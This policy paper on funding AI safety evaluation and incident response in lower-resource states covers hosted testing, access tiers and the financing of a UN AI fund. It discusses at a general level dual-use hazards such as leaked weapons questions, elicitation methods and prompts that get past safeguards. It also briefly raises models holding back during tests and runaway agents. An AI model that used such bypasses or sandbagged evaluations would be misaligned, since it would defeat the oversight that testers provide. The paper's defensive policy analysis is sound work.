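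Access to defensive tools has been just as uneven. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and set up Project Glasswing to help organisations protect themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the project has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Organisations outside the project still benefit when a software maker repairs a flaw and they install the update, but they get no help with software that only they use, such as a national tax system. In June, a US export control order restricted foreign access to Mythos and a related model, so a state that relies on a foreign model for its defence could lose access at short notice.

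### What computer emergency response teams have achieved

Governments have helped set up technical response teams in poorer countries before. The first computer emergency response team opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled many of the computers on the early internet. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which connects such teams, followed in 1990 and now has more than 700 members, many of them company teams, in over 100 countries.

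The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has assessed whether more than 80 countries were ready for a national incident-response team, and has helped some of them, including Ghana, Kenya and Zambia, build one. Its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* counts 139 countries with an active national team, which leaves 55 without one. Regional bodies such as AfricaCERT and the Asia-Pacific group APCERT offer training and contacts. APCERT's members also hold a joint drill every year.

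The number of incident-response teams is a poor measure of how well they work, and there is no good comparison between similar countries with and without a team. Individual cases suggest that a small team can help if it has strong contacts abroad. Estonia set up its national team only a year before cyberattacks hit its banks, media and government websites in 2007. Teams from Finland, Germany and elsewhere helped it block the traffic.

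Costa Rica had a national incident-response team from 2012, but the ransomware attack of 2022 still disrupted tax collection, customs and health services. A team that coordinates the response can't make up for years of poor security in each ministry. The United States later promised Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity, far more than a small response team costs to run. Governments seldom publish what these teams cost, because the funding is usually part of a regulator's or ministry's budget.

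FIRST requires an applicant to find existing members to sponsor it, which helps build trust but makes joining harder for a new team with no contacts. It runs a fellowship for teams from poorer countries. Politics can also affect membership, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI incident could begin in a country that others have cut off, so governments would need to keep at least one line of contact open even then.

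### A new team or an added function

An existing computer emergency response team has a public phone number, foreign contacts and practice in handling confidential reports. Incidents like the two intrusions would reach it anyway, since a hacked ministry doesn't know at first whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. A separate AI team would have to build all this from scratch and compete for the same few engineers.

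Adding AI incidents to an existing response team's work could cost about $154,000 a year. This assumes an engineer at $45,000, a case officer at $40,000, $15,000 in on-call pay, $20,000 for exercises and travel, $20,000 for outside experts and a 10% contingency. The salaries are consistent with those assumed for a small testing unit, and none of the figures come from a real team.

Round-the-clock staffing costs much more than keeping an officer on call. A week has 168 hours, and after leave and training one person covers about 35 of them, so keeping a single desk open takes five people. Two desks would take ten people and cost $400,000 in pay at $40,000 each. For most small states, an officer on call is good enough, because serious incidents will be rare and the officer can wake the right engineer.

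The strongest argument for a separate body is that people may not report harm to a cyber team. In some countries the team belongs to a security service, and a pensioner who has lost her income is unlikely to call it. Cyber teams also keep most cases confidential to protect the victim, but a ministry that wrongly stops pensions should have to explain publicly what it did.

A government can solve much of this without a new team. The AI officer could work in the cyber team and receive weekly reports from the bodies that already hear complaints, such as the ombudsman, the health regulator and the consumer authority. Those bodies would still deal with the people harmed and publish what went wrong. The officer would look for AI systems that appear in reports from several bodies and contact their developers. If the cyber team belongs to a security service that citizens fear, the officer would be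 better placed in the ombudsman's office.

The 55 countries without a national incident-response team should probably build an ordinary cybersecurity team first. It will handle many more hacked email accounts than rogue AI agents, and that routine work will keep its staff in practice.

### Reporting forms and incident databases

A shared form lets one country recognise that its incident resembles another's. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025. Its 29 criteria include who was harmed, how badly and by what kind of system, and only a handful are compulsory. A nurse in a busy clinic won't fill it in, but could answer five questions: what happened, when, which system was involved, who was harmed and whether it is still happening. The national officer could then complete the longer form.

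The OECD also runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports, and the volunteer-run AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports too. An incident in a poorer country is therefore unlikely to be counted unless a journalist writes about it, preferably in English. If a chatbot recommended a wrong dose in a Kiswahili-speaking clinic, the error would probably never appear in either collection.

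Officials can still search these databases for earlier trouble with a supplier before making a purchase. The databases are much less useful for deciding where a fund should spend its money, because sending it to the countries with the most recorded incidents would favour those with strong newspapers. A fund could improve the databases by paying a few local researchers to collect cases from courts, ombudsmen and radio in languages the databases rarely cover. Those cases could also help check any official reports that a grant requires.

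### What the US–China channel offers others

The United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents. The United States had proposed an alert system at talks in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two governments announced a deal days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

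The published text of the US-China agreement on incidents is one sentence long. The White House said the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version is almost identical but says "AI incidents". Both governments also promised a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident".

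Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the US-China channel as a direct way for each government to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what should happen afterwards. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention the channel.

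The text gives other states no direct benefit. It contains no promise to warn a third country, even if an American or Chinese model is damaging that country's power grid. Other states may benefit indirectly if the channel stops the two powers from mistaking an accident for an attack. Avoiding that mistake matters to small states too, because a runaway agent could operate from a rented server in their territory and bring suspicion on a government that knew nothing about it.

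In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published before the September deal, Elmgren and Koh explain why existing hotlines would be inadequate. Calls on the line between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, and China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after the 1999 bombing of its Belgrade embassy or a mid-air collision in 2001. Elmgren and Koh recommend putting the channel in civilian agencies and using it routinely so that it works in an emergency, which is good advice for a national contact point as well.

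They also define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This suits a channel between two great powers, which would soon ignore a channel that was used every day. But this definition would exclude the Australian database case, and probably the stopped pensions. Lower-resource states need a lower threshold for their own reporting, and shouldn't simply copy whatever definition Washington and Beijing agree on.

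A related plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, adds shared definitions and joint reviews after an incident. If the two governments published even short versions of those reviews, other countries could learn from them.

It is unclear whether other countries could ever join. Elmgren and Koh want to begin with two parties because more would slow the talks and bring in competing agendas, though they leave room for wider participation later. MacCarthy and Schonander also think the talks could grow into a network of specialists from many countries, as long as it made no rules. The White House is wary of anything broader. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

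Third states could ask to receive relevant alerts without becoming members. A government that sends an alert about systems in another country could also send it to that country's contact point. This would reveal little, since the sender would already have told its main rival.

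## Sharing tests without sharing dangerous capabilities

A government can usually pass on a warning about an AI system without explaining how to repeat the harm. Sharing tests is riskier, because some contain dual-use knowledge, which can help people cause harm as well as prevent it. A fund that gave such tests to dozens of governments could add to the danger, much as the Multilateral Fund helped to spread the HCFCs that it later paid factories to give up. This risk comes mostly from dangerous-capability evaluations and, to a lesser extent, from safeguard tests, but most of the testing that lower-resource states need is of other kinds.

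### What could leak

The most obvious hazard is the content of the test. To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, specialists write questions that an attacker would need answered, along with a guide for marking the replies. A leak of the marking guide would be worse than a leak of the questions, because the guide contains correct answers that experts have checked. But the questions alone show which steps the experts consider difficult. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone trying to build a dangerous model could also use the test scores to track their progress.

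Testers also develop elicitation methods, which draw out a model's full ability. An early one was to tell the model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their products. A newer method could be as useful to a criminal trying to get more out of a hacking agent as to a tester measuring one.

Tests can uncover weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a flaw in widely used software. These stay dangerous until the developer issues a fix and users install it.

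Model weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

Computing power is a hazard because a recipient could use it to train a dangerous model instead of testing one, but how realistic this worry is depends on the quantity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One chip would need roughly 460 years to do that, assuming 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is about right for a good AI chip. A thousand chips would need five and a half months, and Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres once they reach that size. Modifying a finished model takes far less computing power, so even a small cluster carries some risk, but people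 can already rent one.

| What could leak, riskiest first | How long the danger lasts | How much a lower-resource state needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased frontier model | Until equally capable models are free to download | Hardly at all, since it can test through a connection |
| Questions and answers about weapons | Possibly decades | Very little |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Until users install a fix | A lot for systems it runs, but it needs the fix, not the attack |
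| Elicitation methods | Until they become common knowledge | Somewhat, mainly for testing agents |
| Computing power | As long as the machines are useful | A little for running tests, and no large clusters |

This order puts model weights first because a model can answer follow-up questions and help with many kinds of attack, while a test covers one. The order is a judgment, and one could reasonably put the weapons questions first because knowledge about weapons barely goes out of date.

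Lower-resource states have the least need for the two most dangerous items. Unpatched weaknesses are harder to handle because, as with the cryptography weaknesses of December 2026, each additional government that is warned might leak them. In most cases it should be enough to tell a ministry which product to update or switch off, without explaining how the attack works.

### What rivals could work on together

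Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research countries like the United States and China could do together. They weigh four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose non-AI secrets, since a study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require describing that infrastructure in detail. And it could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

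On this basis, Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the easier areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The parties can agree beforehand what the check will show. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, governments let other countries fly surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner might plant a flaw that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

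Protocols are the other easier area. They are written procedures and standards, such as rules on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it. Writing them mostly means agreeing on things all sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries.

Infrastructure is harder to share because it has so many uses. A partner could use shared computers for harmful purposes or tamper with shared code. Evaluations involve elicitation methods and sensitive test content, and a joint exercise may require giving the partner privileged access to the model and the systems around it. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid either area. They think general testing software, such as Inspect and Moonshot, and tests for false or biased content expose no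 sensitive information.

These judgments rest on expert reasoning rather than measurements, and the experts had great powers in mind. When the partner is a lower-resource state that trains no large models, donors have little reason to fear being overtaken. They have more reason to fear theft, because a small office with weak security is easier to break into. Verification is relatively safe to share, but a state with no large data centres has little to verify at home. Computing power is at the top of the UN's list of what poorer countries need, but it is one of the harder things to share. Protocols are the area that is both low-risk to share and really needed.

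An encouraging precedent comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. It could share them because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Before distributing a test, a fund could similarly check whether a new team can learn to use it without learning anything dangerous.

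### Hosted testing

In hosted testing, the model stays on systems run by its developer or a trusted institute, and the tester sends in questions and receives answers. The tester never holds the weights, so can't lose them. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that a well-built connection can also give testers some tools for looking inside the model without handing it over.

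Under this arrangement, the recipient has to work on someone else's terms. The most common complaint is having too little time. Even Britain's institute and Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A less experienced team would need longer.

Suppose a developer allows 500 agent attempts a day for five working days, or 2,500 in total. The agent test budgeted for a small national unit needs 3,600, because it has 450 tasks with eight attempts at each. The team could cut the test to five attempts per task. But if an agent fails a certain task one time in five, eight attempts have an 83% chance of exposing the failure and five have only a 67% chance, so the team would miss more faults and might not realise it.

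A developer that hosts the model can also read the questions, so the contract should forbid it from keeping them or training on them. A state could avoid this problem by having another country's institute host the model, if the developer agrees.

### Tiers of access

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

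| Level | What the tester gets | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers, with minimal background information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Grey-box | A limited view of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | Releases with a large jump in ability |
| White-box | A full view of the internals and the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

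Testers with less access to a model are more likely to miss its dangerous abilities (false negatives). If they see only its answers, they may struggle to tell whether it can't do something or is refusing or holding back. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps them tell the difference.

These levels mostly describe how far a tester can see inside a model, though, so a fund shouldn't treat them as a scale of danger. Grey-box access can reveal details of a model's size and design, which would mainly hurt the developer commercially. Black-box access reveals less, but it can include a version of the model that never refuses, which Charnock and colleagues warn a malicious evaluator could use to carry out a cyberattack. For a new team, limiting access to versions without safeguards is probably more important than limiting how far it can see inside the model.

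A health ministry that wants to test a clinic chatbot needs only black-box access to the ordinary product, so the tiers would barely affect it. They would hurt a middle-income country that wants to join frontier testing but stays on the lowest tier for years. The fund could reduce this harm by publishing what a team must do to move up.

### Vetting, summaries and secure rooms

Companies and governments can require background checks on anyone who sees sensitive tests. But if Britain vets Kenyan engineers, Kenya has to give a foreign government personal details about its own officials, and may lose a good candidate without hearing why. Delay is also a problem for a small unit. If a quarter of engineers leave each year, they stay for an average of four years, so a six-month wait for clearance would use up an eighth of that time. Vetting also does little to prevent accidental leaks. Charnock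 and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

For weapons tests, the simpler approach is usually for a trusted institute to run the test and share the result but not the test's content. A summary could give the model version, the number of tasks, the model's score with its margin of error, and skilled people's scores on the same tasks. The institute should be careful about listing the tasks the model did best, because an attacker could use that list to decide what to ask the model for.

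The recipient loses the ability to check whether the questions are any good, or whether anyone tried them in Kiswahili. Several governments could restore some of this ability by jointly appointing one vetted specialist to inspect the test for them. There are also technical methods for running a test while keeping its data hidden from the other side. Charnock and colleagues say these still need to become more efficient, and one of them, the secure enclave, requires all parties to be online at once. That is a serious obstacle in a capital with frequent power cuts.

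A secure regional facility would let several states do more sensitive work at a shared site. It could use precautions from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, escorts for visitors and a ban on wireless connections. The states would have to pay for guards, isolated computers, backup power and travel, and agree on a host country that the others trust. The facility would also concentrate the region's most sensitive material in one place. Most regional centres wouldn't need one, because tests of government chatbots don't require that level of security. A secure facility would make sense only if several members had specialists ready to use it.

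### Audits and withdrawal of access

An audit trail records who connected to a system, which files they opened and what they did. The host can use it, along with accounts that expire automatically, to notice odd behaviour and cut someone off. But the host can also use it to see what the tester is looking for, so a developer could watch a government investigate a particular fault and prepare its reply before the government had finished. The logs should therefore go to a security team that doesn't handle the company's dealings with that government, or to an independent auditor.

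A host can revoke access in seconds, but it can't make an engineer forget an elicitation method. This is a good reason to prefer hosted testing over handing out copies, even to a government that everyone trusts today.

The agreement should also limit the power to withdraw access. An emergency suspension for a suspected leak is reasonable if someone other than the developer reviews it within days, but the agreement should prohibit ending access because a government published an embarrassing result.

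### The evidence from civilian nuclear aid

Civilian nuclear assistance is the closest precedent for aid that spread a hazard. From the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and others supplied reactors, fuel and training for peaceful purposes, and some of that help later contributed to weapons programmes.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists, which is worrying for an AI fund.

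Countries that received civilian nuclear aid have kept the equipment and training after the friendly relations that justified the aid ended. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Fuhrmann describes how the United States gave Iran a research reactor, enriched uranium and equipment for handling radioactive material while the two were allies, between 1957 and 1979. From 1988 to 1992, Iran used fuel pellets from that reactor in secret plutonium experiments. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use.

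Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. States that received the agency's aid on the fuel cycle, which covers making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The finding applies to fuel-cycle aid, the most sensitive part of a programme that also supports work such as cancer treatment and crop research.

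Other researchers have disputed the link between aid and weapons. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, argued that the most sensitive transfers, such as bomb designs and the technology for making bomb material, help states acquire weapons. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, report that accounting more fully for what each state could already do overturns this result. They criticise Kroenig, not Fuhrmann, but the question of existing capability applies to both. An industrialised country is more likely to attract nuclear cooperation and better able to build a bomb, so aid and weapons would tend to go together even if the aid made no difference.

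The main opposing study, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), compares how likely countries with and without nuclear power were to start a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000.

| Countries | Years of observation, all countries combined | Chance per year of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor in operation | 5,606 | 0.25% |
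| Power reactor in operation | 592 | 0.17% |
| No reactor in operation or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Reactor in operation or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The answer seems to reverse depending on whether one counts reactors under construction, but these percentages rest on very few cases. They work out to only 15 new weapons programmes in 47 years, four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction. After allowing for wealth and industry, Miller found that these countries had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having an industrial base raised the odds sevenfold. Miller accepts that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases.

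Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. Miller looked at power reactors, while Fuhrmann looked at agreements. More than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a plant, so nuclear aid in general could raise the risk even if power stations don't. An AI fund would mostly provide training and advice, which is closer to what Fuhrmann studied.

Nuclear aid may even hinder a weapons programme. Hymans (2011), writing about Yugoslavia, argues that civilian cooperation can often hamper the growth of weapons capacity in developing countries. Miller attributes this to politics, because an energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, and a country that depends on foreign fuel has more to lose from sanctions. States that wanted to hide a weapons programme, such as Israel and North Korea, did so without a nuclear energy programme as cover.

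The comparison with AI is loose. A bomb needs rare material and large facilities, so foreign help can make a big difference to a government that wants one. Someone who wants to misuse AI can download a model and take a free course, so a fund's training would add little. But Miller's restraints are also weaker for AI, because they deter governments, which have trade to lose, much more than they deter a contractor who copies a file of test questions. The histories seem a better guide here than the statistics, and they suggest being generous with general skills and very careful with anything a recipient could keep and use after relations worsen.

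### When similar models are free to download

One objection to these precautions is that the secrets they protect soon lose their value, because an attacker who can't get the newest closed model can wait for a downloadable one to catch up. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the October gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, which compares the two groups on 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

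This objection is strong for model weights, because it is hard to justify years of vetting to protect something whose equivalent will be free within a year. But a delay of a few months is still useful if defenders use it well. When a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the delay gives software makers time to fix the flaws before everyone has a model that can find them.

The objection fails for weapons questions, which stay dangerous whichever model is newest. Downloadable models make it more valuable to keep elicitation methods secret. A company can watch for misuse of a model it hosts and close the account, but nobody can monitor someone who runs a model at home, or cut off their access if they use a method that doubles the model's success at hacking.

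Downloadable models also help the testers. An engineer in Nairobi can examine one as closely as white-box access would allow, without asking anyone's permission, and no company can revoke that access. The largest models need expensive chips, but a team can learn most of the techniques on a smaller one. Working with downloadable models is probably the best way for a new team to gain experience before it asks a developer for access.

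### Dependence on the companies under test

The opposite objection is that hosted testing makes a government dependent on the company it is supposed to check. The company chooses the model version, the testing hours and the tools. A government that expects to need access again next year might soften a critical report without being asked. The company's home state can also interfere. In June 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to Claude Mythos.

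Nuclear history suggests that such dependence gives suppliers leverage. Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 that produce fuel for the most common type of reactor. In 1978 the United States used its position as a supplier to demand safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied. That demand served a widely shared purpose, but a country that supplies AI could use similar leverage to protect one of its companies from a bad test result.

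Charnock and colleagues are fairly optimistic that practices from other industries can manage the risks of wider access. Their examples include banking and medicine, where regulators have legal power over the firms they inspect. A small country's testing unit has no legal power over a developer in California, so the same procedures would leave it in a weaker position than those regulators.

A fund could improve the terms by negotiating for many governments at once, since a developer that refused would be refusing all of them. It could ask for a minimum testing period, continued access to the same version so that others can repeat the test, and the right to publish results after giving the developer time to fix dangerous faults. But no contract can override an American export order, so some dependence would remain.

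Whether a lower-resource state should rely on others for testing depends on the test. It gives up little by relying on them to test for weapons and advanced hacking capabilities, and running those tests itself would spread the hazardous material more widely. But it should not depend on a supplier's goodwill for tests of the systems that decide its citizens' pensions or medical care. It can make testing a condition of buying those systems.

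### Capacity that carries almost no such risk

Nearly everything in the $460,000 budget for a small testing unit is safe to share. This includes methods for writing realistic questions for a clinic chatbot, grading the answers in local languages and working out the margin of error, as well as contract templates, incident forms, contact points and training in how to read a developer's safety report. None of this teaches people how to build a weapon, so a fund could publish all of it for anyone to use.

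Bucknall and colleagues also suggest testing the tools that monitor an AI system for misuse or odd behaviour, which they think avoids the risks of testing the models directly. Such testing would suit a response team that has to decide whether a supplier's monitoring is good enough for a tax office.

Fuhrmann's finding about innocuous training is a reason for some humility, since an engineer who learns to test AI also learns to use it better. But much of this teaching is already available online, so withholding it from a government would hurt that government a lot while adding very little protection.

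A team that checks a model's safeguards in Telugu or Kiswahili will sometimes find a wording that defeats them. The team should still take the ordinary precaution of sending that wording to the developer and leaving it out of the public report until there is a fix.

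## Who would pay and who would decide

Most of what a lower-resource state needs for testing and incident response is cheap and safe to share, but somebody has to pay the salaries every year. At the salaries assumed for a lower-middle-income country, a small testing unit and an AI function in a cyber response team would together cost about $615,000 a year. Forty countries would need about $25 million a year, less than the United States alone was due to pay the Multilateral Fund annually. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI has a target of $3 billion, but its design does not provide for this work.

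### The Global Fund for AI

The idea came from an advisory body on AI appointed by the UN Secretary-General. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it argued that no existing fund had the size or mandate to give every country a minimum ability to use and adapt AI. The UN's own funds struggled to raise private money, had few AI specialists and didn't always pay bodies outside the UN.

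In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology adopted in September 2024, governments asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). They therefore left out compulsory contributions before anyone had designed the fund.

In July 2025, Guterres presented a design for a fund in which governments and foundations would pool $1 billion to $3 billion. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, some recipient representatives and others would guide the spending, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. The UN report doesn't say how many seats recipients would get or how the committee would vote.

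The fund would help the least prepared countries first. It would try to move a group of them up one level of readiness within two to four years and then close. Some of the money would be ordinary grants and some would depend on results, as at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

Guterres also suggested that technology companies donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. France, its main backer, collects that charge by law, but a technology company could stop donating at any time.

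Another option in the report is a debt swap, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt and the government spends the same amount on AI. This could suit testing because most of the cost is local salaries, which a government can pay in its own currency.

Progress since then has been slow. Soon after submitting the report, Guterres promised in a United Nations speech to hold consultations on setting up the fund. At the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he told a conference in Shanghai he would soon present recommendations for the fund. The fund was still a proposal in late November, when the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global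 Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

No government or company appears to have pledged money to the fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the fund will need a new champion. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the change of leadership as coming at a critical time for AI governance.

### How much of it would pay for testing

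On paper, none of the money would go to safety testing or incident response. Neither appears in the six areas of need in Guterres's report: computing power, data, models, skills, a national strategy and international cooperation. The closest the report comes is an example of good practice, a German course that teaches officials about impact assessments and how to buy AI.

The advisory body had been a little broader, listing testing and benchmarking tools among the things a fund could supply. Guterres has named safety standards as one of the gaps to close. But his Delhi speech promised "skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems" (Daily Tribune, 2026).

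A testing unit could probably apply for money under "skills", but it would then depend on a fund that is due to close within a few years, while testing has to continue indefinitely. A three-year programme for forty countries would cost about $74 million, or 2.5% of the $3 billion target, so reserving a small share for testing would hardly affect the rest of the fund.

It is less clear that recipients want a reserved share. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, supports the fund as a way to finance AI infrastructure. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before that meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and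 colleagues, 2026). A fund that waits for governments to apply may get many requests for computers and few for testers.

Outside experts have also separated testing from funding. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but puts its voluntary trust fund in a different annex, alongside shared computing and datasets.

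The Bridgetown summit may offer a better opening. Guterres called there for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop the framework within a year. Unlike the Global Fund for AI, a fund attached to such a framework would have a set of tasks that countries have agreed to carry out and whose cost can be estimated. Even in Bridgetown, though, the most concrete spending proposal was to buy shared regional pools of processors.

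### Networks, rival institutions and private money

The UN's network of AI capacity centres is further along than the fund. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. The network relies largely on contributions in kind, such as courses, expert time and access to computers, so it can begin without a large budget. But whoever runs a centre also pays for it and decides what it offers. A ministry that needs a Kiswahili test of a clinic chatbot would depend on a centre choosing to provide one.

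UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposed an AI centre and network modelled on the CTCN in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. This model might work better for AI testing than for climate technology. Officials who want to test a chatbot often need only an expert to design the questions or check an AI grader, while those who ask for help with a power grid eventually need equipment, which the CTCN can't buy. An AI version would still need steadier funding than the CTCN has, and it would need to hire experts more quickly.

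China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperating on innovation, and it is unclear how much money it will have or whether it will fund any testing. Separately, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks. Such a pool is closer to what a testing unit needs than anything in the Global Fund for AI's design, as long as members can use the tools on Chinese models as freely as on American ones.

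The United States has set up alternatives too. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer. At the initiative's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. The first grants, worth $1 million to $50 million each, are for a system to speed up shipments, starting with Panama's ports. This shows that the United States will pay for AI cooperation it supports, though so far the money is for trade.

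Private and mixed funding is larger. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, a study from Oxford University, list several recent commitments:

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, a coalition of governments, foundations and companies | $400 million | Public datasets and open tools |
| Gates Foundation and Rwanda | $7.5 million | AI in health, farming and education |
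| Google | $37 million | AI across Africa |
| Microsoft in South Africa | $300 million | Commercial investment |
| Microsoft in Indonesia | $1.7 billion | Commercial investment |

The study also gives $14.7 billion for Microsoft in Brazil, but this looks like a currency error. Microsoft announced 14.7 billion reais, worth about $2.7 billion at the time.

The commercial sums are much larger than the rest, but companies spend that money where they expect customers. The $7.5 million Rwandan pledge is a more useful comparison, because the same amount would pay for one country's testing unit and AI response work for twelve years. African leaders have also proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, though Guterres's report warns that many such announcements don't say where the money will come from. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get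 nothing.

Bilateral aid is probably the quickest way to fund evaluation capacity. Britain and Canada already support the AI safety hub in Cape Town, and neither needed a treaty. But a new government in London or Ottawa could end the support just as quickly.

### What the Oxford study found

Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds to find out which features might work for AI. Three were in health (including Gavi, the vaccine alliance), four in climate and the environment, and one in infrastructure. The ninth was the UN Technology Bank, which helps the least developed countries with science and technology. Unfortunately, they left out the Multilateral Fund, whose equal split of votes is a clear example of the shared control they recommend.

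*Building AI safety evaluation capacity in lower-resource states* compares nine funds chosen because they have little in common apart from paying for public goods in poorer countries. If the successful ones still share a feature, that feature may explain their success. The paper first identifies such features through a broad review, then checks them against the nine funds. This check is a weak test because the features came partly from those same funds. The paper calls its results hypotheses, which is fair, and notes that nobody has yet tried them on AI.

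The proposed fund would have five features. To share power, independent experts would review proposals and no contributor would hold more than 20% of the votes. Money would come in cycles of three to five years, with a reserve covering twelve months of spending. Countries would write their own investment plans. Managers would measure progress with a few clear indicators and revise them as they learn. The fund would also have audits, whistleblower protection and conflict-of-interest rules.

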